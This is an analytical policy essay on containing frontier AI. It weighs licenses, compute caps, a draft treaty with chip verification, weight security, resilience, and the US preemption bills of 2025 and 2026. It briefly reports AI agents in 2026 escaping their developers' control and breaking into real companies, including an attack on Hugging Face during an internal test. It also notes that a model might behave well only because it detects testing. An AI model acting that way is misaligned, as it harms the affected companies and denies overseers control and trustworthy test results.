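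The government also has little capacity to test models. The Commerce Department's testing center has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, and officials recently asked its staff to report informally to the White House, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In September, after reports of AI agents escaping their developers' control, Trump asked the leading companies to join a voluntary pact based on "tremendous self-policing". The administration has not explained how it will check whether the companies police themselves.

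Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the United States lacks both a trusted process for evaluating models and proportionate remedies. With such remedies, officials could have given Anthropic ten days to fix the filter, or blocked only security-related requests in the meantime. By contrast, Ritchie points out that Britain's AI Security Institute has the expertise to find a serious risk but cannot make a company submit or fix a model.

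Conner wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict models, subject to public disclosure and court review. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for something similar days before the letter arrived. He wanted the government to be able to block a model that outside evaluators found unacceptably dangerous, with protection against political favoritism.

### Licenses for large training runs

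A license to release a model comes too late if the model can do damage during testing, as OpenAI's agents did in July. Some researchers would therefore require a license before training. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) considered licenses for developing or deploying frontier models, with a supervisory authority to enforce them.

Under one version, a company planning a training run of more than 10^26 FLOP would first send the regulator its compute estimate, security plan and testing plan. It would pause at agreed points to test the partly trained model, and would continue only if its safeguards were adequate for what the model could do. It would need a second approval to release the finished model.

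Requiring government approval before an AI model is released would resemble drug approval, but a drug company tests its product against a named disease. The AI regulator would have to choose a few dangers to test for, such as hacking and biological weapons, and would learn little about the rest. Rulemaking also takes years in the United States, while developers release new models every few months. Congress could set the main requirements and let the regulator update the tests.

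A large training run is at least hard to hide. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and a training run might use 40 percent of that. With 100,000 chips, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take:

**10^26 ÷ (100,000 × 0.4 × 10^15) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days**

The chips and their supporting equipment would draw roughly 140 megawatts, about as much as 100,000 American homes. The electric utility and the companies that sold the chips would notice.

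### Security against theft

A license also does little good if somebody steals the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research organization RAND, identified 38 ways to attack a developer, from bribing employees to exploiting unknown software flaws. It described five levels of security, and the highest should stop most operations by the most capable governments. RAND thought reaching that level would take years and require help from national security agencies.

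One defense against theft relies on the size of the weights. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. If the developer lets the servers that hold the weights send out only one megabyte a second, a thief needs 23 days to copy them over the network, which gives the developer time to notice. An employee who can walk out with a hard drive avoids this limit, so the developer also has to control physical access.

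Security against theft is probably the least controversial form of containment, because it protects the company's property as well as the public. But a company has too little reason to pay for the highest level of security, since it would bear only part of the harm a thief could do with the model.

### Compute caps and a treaty

A license lets a company train a large model if the company meets certain conditions, whereas a cap forbids training it. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing AI that outperforms people at essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there is broad scientific consensus that such AI can be developed safely and controllably, and strong public support for developing it. The signatories include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The statement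 is a few sentences long and does not explain how to enforce the ban.

The next month, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, published a draft treaty that tries to explain this. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, one-hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53, and monitor runs above 10^22. People could keep using existing models.

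The coalition would also track AI chips. Anyone with computing power equal to more than 16 H100s would have to keep the chips in a registered, monitored facility. That limit seems extremely low, but the same arithmetic explains it:

| H100 chips | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours |
| 1,000 | 29 days |
| 16 | 5 years |

A hidden group of 1,000 chips could break a cap of 10^24 operations in a month while drawing about 1.4 megawatts, no more than a large office building might. That cap is therefore much harder to verify than one of 10^26 and requires far more intrusive inspections.

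Inspectors could check a chip's location by sending it a coded signal from a nearby server and timing the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,500 kilometers of the server. To let inspectors check what the chips are doing, *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that the chips save occasional snapshots of the model's weights during training. Inspectors would choose segments of the run at random, repeat the calculations, and see whether they arrived at the next snapshot. If 5 percent of the segments were false, checking 100 random segments would catch at least one false segment more than 99 percent of the time.

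These methods work only for chips that inspectors know about. Countries would need records from chip factories and protection for whistleblowers, and they would have to trust that a rival's secret service had not diverted a few thousand chips. New chips would be easier to track because few companies make advanced ones, but many chips are already in use.

Britain has proposed something much weaker than the draft treaty. The UK Prime Minister's Office (November 2026), in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, announced that Andy Burnham will use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact", in which nations would agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. It would not include a limit on training, but agreement on independent checks would make it easier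 for governments to verify a limit later. The compact is more likely to be accepted than the treaty because governments would have to give up much less.

### The argument from irreversible harm

Advocates of strong containment argue mainly that some harms from AI would be irreversible and might come without smaller incidents to warn of them. Compensation afterward would then be useless, so they conclude that governments need to act before the harm occurs.

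The first premise is true in a weak sense because every death is irreversible, but societies still allow cars even though they kill people. The argument for containment depends on harm from which a society could not recover, such as an engineered pandemic or a system that escapes human control and cannot be shut off. The pandemic case is easier to defend. Ritchie argues that someone who makes a virus can keep trying after a failure, while defenders have to succeed quickly each time.

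Experts disagree much more about loss of control. Ritchie quotes Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance that AI goes "really, really badly" and Elon Musk's estimate of a 20 percent chance of "annihilation". Nobody can check these estimates, but they come from people building the technology, so it would be odd to dismiss them completely.

The events of 2026 are partial evidence against the second premise. AI agents broke into real companies and did modest damage, which gave the world a warning about loss of control. But a warning helps only if it concerns the danger that comes next. Security staff can learn from a break-in how to isolate tests, but they learn almost nothing about viruses. A more capable model might also behave well in tests because it detects that it is being tested. The premise is only that a disaster *might* come without warning, which is hard to deny, but critics can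 fairly ask how likely that is before they accept expensive restrictions.

The third premise is the strongest, since no developer could pay for a trillion-dollar disaster. Criminal penalties would not make up for this, because the threat of prison would not deter an executive who expects to die in the disaster.

Even if all three premises are true, they show only that some action should be taken before the harm occurs, not whether it should be a 30-day review, a license or a worldwide ban. That choice depends on how likely the disaster is, how much each measure would reduce that likelihood, and what its drawbacks would be.

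### Whether anyone can certify a model as safe

Some supporters of a ban add that no test could show that a superintelligent system is safe. *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) proved that no general procedure can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will harm people.

The proof works by contradiction. For any harmless calculation, one can write a program that performs it and then does something harmful. This program causes harm only if the calculation finishes, so if such a procedure existed, it could determine whether any calculation will finish. The mathematician Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for all programs.

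This result rules out a perfect test for every possible program, but engineers can still prove that particular programs are safe. For example, anyone can verify that a program that prints the number 7 and stops is harmless. A regulator can also reject every program it cannot verify, although this means rejecting some safe ones. The proof uses nothing specific to intelligence, so it applies to all software, including flight-control systems. In practice, today's models are hard to certify because nobody fully understands how their billions of weights produce an answer.

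### Efficiency gains and open weights

Compute caps get weaker as researchers learn to train models more efficiently. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If that continued, the power of a model trained at the cap would grow like this:

**equivalent compute = cap × 2^(months ÷ 8)**

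If the compute needed to train a model of a given capability halves every eight months, then after four years a run of 10^24 FLOP could produce a model that would have taken 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP at the start, or 64 times as much. The halving time is uncertain. If it were 14 months, the factor would be about 11, and if it were five months, the factor would be nearly 800.

Governments could keep lowering the cap, but they would then have to inspect smaller and smaller groups of chips. The draft treaty would instead restrict research that makes training more efficient. That is far more intrusive than inspecting data centers, because officials would have to decide which mathematics and code people could publish. The cap itself would slow some of this research, since scientists often need large experiments to learn whether an idea works, but it would not stop someone from finding a better method on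 paper.

Published weights cause a more immediate problem. In Anthropic's tests, Kimi K2.7, a model from a Chinese developer that publishes its weights, was among those that could find the same vulnerabilities as Fable. An American export order cannot recall such a model. Graylin and Rosenwasser conclude that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading and that the United States should concentrate on regulating AI at home. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, thinks controls can still work at the right chokepoints.

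American law also limits how the government can restrict domestic developers who want to publish model weights. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that recent rulings leave federal regulators little room to act. If weights count as speech, requiring a license to publish them could be a prior restraint. Courts rarely allow prior restraints, which block speech before anyone hears it. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks the question is unsettled and recommends building free speech protections into any licensing system.

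Supporters of containment can reply that a delay is valuable even if the technology eventually spreads. If open models reach a dangerous level six months after the leading closed ones, defenders have six months to repair the software flaws the closed models find. This argument is persuasive for hacking, where a repair can remove the danger, but weaker for biological weapons, because six months may not be long enough to prepare for an unknown virus.

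### Concentration of power

Whoever decides which models people may use could abuse that power. The James Madison Institute warns that an administration able to block a company's revenue could first ask for safety tests and later demand control over what a model may say. Conner gives the example of a president who secretly lets one party's national committee use a new model before an election and keeps it from the other party's. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* notes that the government could use reviews and export controls both to improve safety and to discipline companies it dislikes.

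Published rules, equal treatment and quick access to a judge would reduce this danger. The June order had none of these protections, so it is good evidence against unchecked executive power but weaker evidence against licensing by statute. Leaving such decisions to companies also concentrates power, as with early access to Mythos. Governments outside the United States have little influence either way, and Ritchie objects that Britain had no say in Washington's order to cut off foreigners.

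Government power would be harder to limit under a global treaty. Governments would control most of the world's advanced chips, and some governments have no independent courts. They might exempt their own military projects or keep the restrictions long after the danger had passed. A treaty would also need a response to countries that refused to join, which could range from trade sanctions to sabotage.

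### Lost benefits

The June withdrawal also hurt the people who defend computer systems, angered Europeans and helped Chinese competitors, according to CEPA, a think tank. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, whose author has supported AI oversight, concludes that the withdrawal did not improve safety.

A planned review before release should cost less than a sudden withdrawal, because customers do not yet depend on the model. If a model would bring its users $10 billion in benefits a year, delaying it 30 days for a review costs about $820 million. If the review would halve the chance of a $1 trillion disaster, it is worth the delay whenever that chance is above roughly 1 in 600. The review's expected benefit is $5 billion if the chance is 1 percent, but only $50 million if it is 0.01 percent. Much of the disagreement about reviews is over how likely such a disaster is.

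A long halt costs far more. If it deprived the world of $500 billion in benefits a year for ten years, it would have to prevent something much worse than a 1 percent chance of a $1 trillion loss to be worthwhile. Most supporters of the draft treaty think it would, because they fear human extinction. People who consider extinction very unlikely will reasonably reject a halt that means ten years without better medical research.

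Countries that reject a model may also lose tools they could use to protect themselves. If an American model helped someone create a pandemic, Britain would suffer whether or not it had banned that model, and might wish it had the model's help in finding a cure. Ritchie accepts that this argument has some merit but points out that it applies only to the most severe international risks. A ban on chatbots that start sexual conversations with children, for example, would protect British children whatever other countries did.

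### Resilience as an alternative

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call for more effort to make society harder to damage, and describe this societal resilience as the most neglected defense against AI risks. They consider AI transformative and expect its capabilities to improve quickly, but think the time people and organizations take to adapt will limit how fast it affects society. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this would lead to superintelligence.

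For hacking, resilience means repairing software, keeping backups and ensuring hospitals can work for a week without their computers. For biological attacks, it means screening orders for synthetic DNA, monitoring wastewater for new viruses and stockpiling masks. These measures work whether the attacker used a licensed American model, a stolen one or a free download. They also help against ordinary criminals and natural pandemics, so they are worth some expense even if fears about AI prove exaggerated.

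Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands could make society more fragile, because everyone would depend on those few systems and their safeguards. The June withdrawal was a mild example, since companies that used Mythos 5 to find their own vulnerabilities suddenly lost access to it.

Resilience has limits as well. Many hospitals and water companies have known for years that their software is insecure but have not found the money or staff to replace it. A stockpile of masks would slow a pandemic but might not stop it, and nobody has described a convincing defense against a system that can outthink everyone trying to contain it. For hacking, at least, resilience and pre-release review can work together, because a 30-day review lets some defenders use a new model before attackers can, though they still need enough staff to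 fix the flaws it finds.

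## Whether each approach distracts from the other

Governments have limited money and time to deal with insecure hospitals, biased hiring tools and dangerous models. Since 2023, people in each camp have accused the other of taking more than its share of government attention. "Distraction" can mean several things, and each needs its own evidence. Warnings of catastrophe might make the public care less about biased software or reduce news coverage of it. They might also draw away grants and researchers, use up legislators' time, or lead legislators to trade away one kind of protection to get another. Rules about uses could distract from work on advanced systems in the same ways.

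### The charge against warnings of catastrophe

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Within days, four researchers known for a 2021 paper on the dangers of language models replied in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023). They wrote that it is "dangerous to distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse" and complained that the letter addressed none of the harm already happening, such as the exploitation of workers, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few companies.

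They also argued that describing software as a powerful mind shifts blame from the companies that build it to the software itself. California's attorney general made a similar point in 2026 when he dismissed talk of "rogue" AI in his suit against OpenAI. This argument about blame could be right even if warnings of catastrophe did not distract from other problems.

In June 2023, an editorial in the journal *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Price and Connelly (2023) quote and dispute the editorial in *Nature and the Machines*. In *Scientific American*, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender went further than the editorial, accusing corporate laboratories of using pseudoscientific reports to "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios".

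One version of the charge is that talk of extinction makes AI sound powerful, which attracts investment and hype, which in turn draw attention from present harm. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) gives a simpler explanation for the investment, which is that ChatGPT attracted it and it then made more people worry about extinction. The paper also doubts that more hype would necessarily distract from present harm, but it accepts that executives could distract from it by resisting regulation while promoting self-regulation. That seems right, but the complaint is about what the executives want from lawmakers, and they could use the same tactic with promises to fix bias.

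### The charge against product rules

Leicht argues the reverse in *AI Is Not A Product*. He says advocates of AI regulation have limited political capital and are using too much of it on rules that treat AI like a toaster or a car. Such rules address one harm at a time. A model that tutors children well may also help criminals, because both uses depend on its general knowledge, and a regulator who looks only at crime will ignore the tutoring. As AI spreads, each affected industry or interest group will ask for its own restriction. Leicht expects the accumulated rules to provoke a backlash that removes the useful ones as well.

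He also thinks product rules miss some of the worst dangers, because they do not cover a model that a company uses only in-house, and a company in a desperate race may break the rules and accept the penalty. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face is good evidence for the first point, because it happened during an internal test.

Leicht would rather regulate what goes into AI, through transparency requirements, rules for the companies that build it and control over computing power. He admits that this means accepting "some preventable near-future harms", such as scams and lost jobs. The people harmed might reasonably ask why protecting them is a lower priority. His argument assumes that political capital is fixed, but he offers no measure of it, and a law that visibly helps people could make the next one easier to pass.

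### Hoes and Gilardi's experiments

The best evidence on public concern comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people:

- Study 1 had 3,000 participants in the United States.
- Study 2 had 1,500 in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom.
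- Study 3 had 4,800 in the United States.

Each participant joined only one study. Some read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI causing a catastrophe. Others read five about AI's immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in writing style would not affect the results.

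Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits on how capable AI was of causing them, how likely they were within ten years, and how large their impact would be if they happened. Not every study included all three questions. The table shows how reading the existential headlines changed the ratings. The P value is the chance of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted because the researchers tested many hypotheses. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

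| Rating | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
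| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If existential headlines distracted people from immediate harm, their ratings of it should have fallen. Only the rating of its impact in Study 2 fell, and that drop narrowly missed statistical significance. The larger Study 3 did not reproduce it. That study's unadjusted P value of 0.45 implies that the true effect probably lies between about −0.2 and +0.4, so a drop of 0.42, as in Study 2, is unlikely. In Study 1, the existential headlines made people more worried about what AI could do now.

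Participants in every group in Study 3 also rated AI as much more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and much more likely to do so. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is somewhat surprising because existential harm could include human extinction.

The experiment is good evidence against the idea that a frightening headline makes readers forget about bias. But participants read five headlines once, and years of coverage might have a different effect. Participants could also report more worry about everything, because they didn't have to lower one rating to raise another. Legislators with limited time and foundations with limited budgets do have to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, similarly says that the finding counts against distraction in individuals but does not show what happens to funding,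 expertise and regulators' attention.

Campaigners who want to mobilize people may have little reason to neglect present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who come from campaign and policy organizations, concluded that messages about extinction had not produced lasting public action. Messages about jobs, relationships or mental health raised concern more.

### News, grants and lawmakers' time

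Warnings of extinction suddenly became prominent in the spring of 2023, which provides a rough test of whether they distracted news coverage and funding from other concerns. In the following months, Google searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" were more common than in the months just after ChatGPT's launch, while searches for lethal autonomous weapons fell. This is weak evidence, because OpenAI released GPT-4 that March and interest in everything about AI was growing. Some of the coverage of extinction was hostile. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Washington Post* article, published a week after *Nature*'s editorial, that called the danger "a purely hypothetical risk".

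Grants for work on AI's present effects also grew. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, $570,000 over five years, or $114,000 a year. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. Ford's support for the research institute that Gebru founded rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present effects.

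These groups might have received even more without the extinction debate, and foundations often plan grants many months ahead. But the figures make a sudden collapse in funding very unlikely. And if a donor who pays for research on AI catastrophes would otherwise have funded malaria nets, researchers on hiring bias lost nothing. Researchers' time is harder to assess, because a computer scientist who now studies deception in models might otherwise have studied fairness.

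Summits have a fixed number of sessions, so distraction is easier to see there. At Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects such as misuse and loss of control, and the other covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organizers said other international bodies were already working on those last problems. At the 2025 summit in Paris, policymakers moved away from existential risk, according to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*. Brookings welcomed the change and wanted most effort to go to more urgent risks, but warned policymakers not to lose sight of the larger danger. Each camp has therefore lost some time at a summit, but this doesn't show that either has lost legislation as a result.

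Legislatures have more room than summits to pursue both approaches. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a committee of Britain's House of Lords warned policymakers not to let apocalyptic fears distract them from immediate problems. The same committee would not rule out catastrophic risks. In 2024 the California legislature evidently had time for both approaches, since it sent Newsom more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks, which he signed, as well as SB 1047, which he vetoed. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI also combined the two, addressing bias, fraud and jobs and requiring developers to report very large training runs. Trump revoked the whole order in January 2025.

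The EU postponed its rules for sensitive uses of AI but kept those for models. Unfinished technical standards and unprepared national regulators explain much of that delay, so it is weaker evidence than it seems that focusing on advanced systems distracts from regulating uses.

### The December 2025 order

Legislators could trade one concern for the other most directly through federal preemption. Congress might offer a new law on catastrophic risk in exchange for ending state laws on discrimination, or the reverse.

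The first big attempt to block state AI laws would have blocked both rules on uses and rules on advanced systems. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decisions, with some exceptions. The Senate removed that provision by 99 votes to 1.

Trump then turned to an executive order, and *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI* describes a version that leaked in November 2025. The draft said California's SB 53 rested on a "purely speculative suspicion" that AI might be catastrophic, and it blamed "a fear-based regulatory capture strategy" for both California's and Colorado's laws. The final order, signed on December 11 and published by the White House as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, names only Colorado's law, objecting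 that its ban on algorithmic discrimination might force models to give false results.

A president cannot repeal a state law by order, so this one works indirectly:

- The attorney general must set up a task force to sue over state AI laws. The Justice Department later joined xAI's suit against Colorado.
- The Commerce Department must list "onerous" state laws, and states on the list can lose part of their federal broadband money.
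- The Federal Communications Commission must consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules.
- Trump's advisers must draft a law for Congress that preempts conflicting state laws.

The order no longer names SB 53, but the law mostly requires disclosure, so a weak federal standard could leave little of it in force. The order therefore threatens both laws on discrimination and laws on catastrophe. It tells Trump's advisers not to propose preempting state laws on child safety, but makes no exception for civil rights laws. The child safety exception does not bind the task force or protect a state's broadband money.

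### The federal bills of 2026

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The draft would have overridden some state laws, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the override would have lasted three years. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the draft could displace several state laws imposing duties on developers, including the three that cover frontier developers.

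This is the closest any of the bills came to trading one concern for the other, because "developer" can include the vendor of a hiring tool. Colorado's new law makes vendors tell employers about a tool's known limitations. If a federal law ended that duty, a hospital might have very little to tell a rejected nurse about the software that ranked her. Congress would have gained oversight of frontier models partly by removing a protection for job applicants.

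Supporters of containment also criticized the draft. A safety group told Roll Call that it did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed but judged it harmful overall because it would override so many state laws.

On July 23, Obernolte, Trahan and others introduced the frontier provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). The bill would require the largest developers to publish risk frameworks, report incidents and submit to independent audits, with lighter duties for smaller developers (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

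On October 16, Politico published a leaked draft of a bill that Anthropic had written. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could seek to block a model, and it would have to persuade a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk. That risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control, and involve either more than $1 billion in damage or death or serious injury to more than 50 people, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

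Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, adds that the court would owe no deference to the Commerce Department or to independent evaluators. The judge would have to consider how an order would hurt the developer, its users and the public, but Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, pointed out that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available. Anthropic had reason to want a judge involved after the department cut off its models by letter in June, but that doesn't justify listing only the harms an order would cause.

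The table shows what each measure would do to state laws:

| Measure | State laws on frontier developers | State laws on automated decisions | Laws it would spare |
|---|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, 2025 | Blocked for ten years | Blocked for ten years | Laws that treat AI like other technology |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Open to lawsuits, funding cuts and a federal disclosure standard | Open to lawsuits and funding cuts, with Colorado's law named | Child safety, but only in the bill that advisers draft |
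| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Could lapse for three years | Duties on developers could lapse too | Probably many duties on deployers |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Overridden | Probably unaffected | Child safety and some other laws |
| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | Overridden, and states could not suspend a model over catastrophic risk | Probably unaffected | Child safety and civil rights |

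The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft mostly replace state rules on catastrophe with federal ones, so a job applicant in Colorado would lose little under either. People who worry about catastrophe could lose the most, especially under Anthropic's draft. That draft would override the three state laws and never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could strengthen the rules. Hashim considers its provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research better than the FRONTIER Act's.

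Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He also said the draft did not include everything Anthropic wants in law. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) replied that circulating a bill shows what a company would settle for.

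Lawmakers can also neglect a concern without repealing anything. The Great American AI Act draft contained no protections for children, and Obernolte's spokesperson said he wanted to put them in separate legislation. In the Senate, Republican Marsha Blackburn's rival bill had strict safeguards for children (The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*). Separate bills let each subject get proper attention, but Congress has passed few AI laws. If it passes a frontier law and then turns to other issues, children or job applicants may wait years for protections.

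So far, the most aggressive attempts at preemption have come from people who want less state regulation of both kinds. The 2025 moratorium and the December order targeted laws on both discrimination and catastrophe, so both camps have an interest in resisting them. A future bargain could still set the camps against each other, particularly if a bill gives one camp what it wants but includes a definition, which few people read, that overrides state laws the other camp supports.

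### Joining the two agendas

Some people think the two concerns usually help each other. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues that claims that one distracts from the other are generally false. Brauner and Chan, in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, suggested in 2023 that fixing AI's current problems could help prevent extinction. One shared problem is that nobody fully understands how a large model produces its answers. Research that solved it would help both a lender who needs to know why its model refused an applicant and a regulator who needs to know whether a model that behaved well in a test will keep behaving well.

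The camps also want some of the same laws. Gebru and colleagues agreed with the pause letter's call for systems that distinguish real from synthetic media. They also wanted companies to disclose their training data and model designs. Both camps have since supported audits and incident reports, though the measures each supports under those names differ in practice.

Auditing a hiring tool requires records of who applied, who advanced, and their race and sex, while auditing a frontier model requires people who can try to break into a power grid with it. Few firms could do both well, but the same rules can apply to both kinds of auditor. In New York, some employers paid for an audit and then decided not to publish it. Anthropic's draft would let evaluators certify themselves, and Bullock expects them to compete as a result to offer "the least bothersome audits available". Both problems are reasons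 to require that auditors meet outside standards, get full access and publish bad results.

Incident reports are harder to combine. A developer can report an escaped agent within 72 hours because someone can see that it escaped, but bias usually cannot be seen in a single event. Suppose a tool advances half of all applicants but favors one group by 2.12 percentage points, as GPT-3.5-turbo did. An auditor would need about 8,700 applicants from each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap at the usual standard of statistical significance, so no single rejected applicant could report it. A shared public register would still be useful for faults visible in one case, such as a chatbot giving dangerous medical advice, and might show that hospitals and schools were having trouble with the same model.

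The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh connects the two agendas more ambitiously. She distinguishes a *decisive* catastrophe, such as a superintelligent system suddenly taking control, from an *accumulative* one, in which many smaller harms gradually weaken a society until a shock it would once have survived brings it down. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) made the related argument that today's AI could worsen other existential risks. The paper describes its analysis as a first step and calls for estimates of how likely the different routes to disaster are.

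The argument works like this:

**yearly chance of collapse = chance of a severe shock × chance that society fails to recover**

Work on present harm could prevent a catastrophe without anyone containing a superintelligence. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a severe shock has a 2 percent chance of happening each year and society has a 5 percent chance of failing to recover from one. The chance of collapse is then 0.1 percent a year. If fraud, fake videos and insecure software raise the chance of failing to recover to 20 percent, the chance of collapse rises to 0.4 percent. Repairing that damage would reduce the risk as much as cutting the chance of a shock from 2 percent to 0.5 percent.

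Deciding which harms to count toward a collapse is difficult. Fake emergency broadcasts could plausibly stop people from following instructions in a pandemic. A résumé tool that favors men by two points is unfair, but it would hardly affect whether a country survives a pandemic. People who campaign against biased hiring should therefore be wary of relying on this argument, because applicants deserve fair treatment whether or not it prevents a collapse. The accumulative account also gives little guidance on sudden dangers, such as someone using a stolen model to help design a virus.

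One reply to the concern that each approach distracts from the other is that the two problems need different regulators and remedies. A hiring regulator needs labor economists, access to employers' records and the power to get compensation for applicants. A frontier regulator needs hackers and biologists, and the power to stop a release within days. The two regulators would compete for public money, but seldom for the same staff. With separate agencies, emergencies at frontier companies also wouldn't delay ordinary complaints, as they could at the EU's AI Office.

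The agencies would still need to exchange information, since many hiring tools run on a frontier company's model. A frontier auditor who found that a model suggested lower salaries for women could warn the hiring regulator, which might otherwise have to find the same fault separately in hundreds of products. But the law would have to let the auditor share the finding even though it has nothing to do with catastrophic risk.
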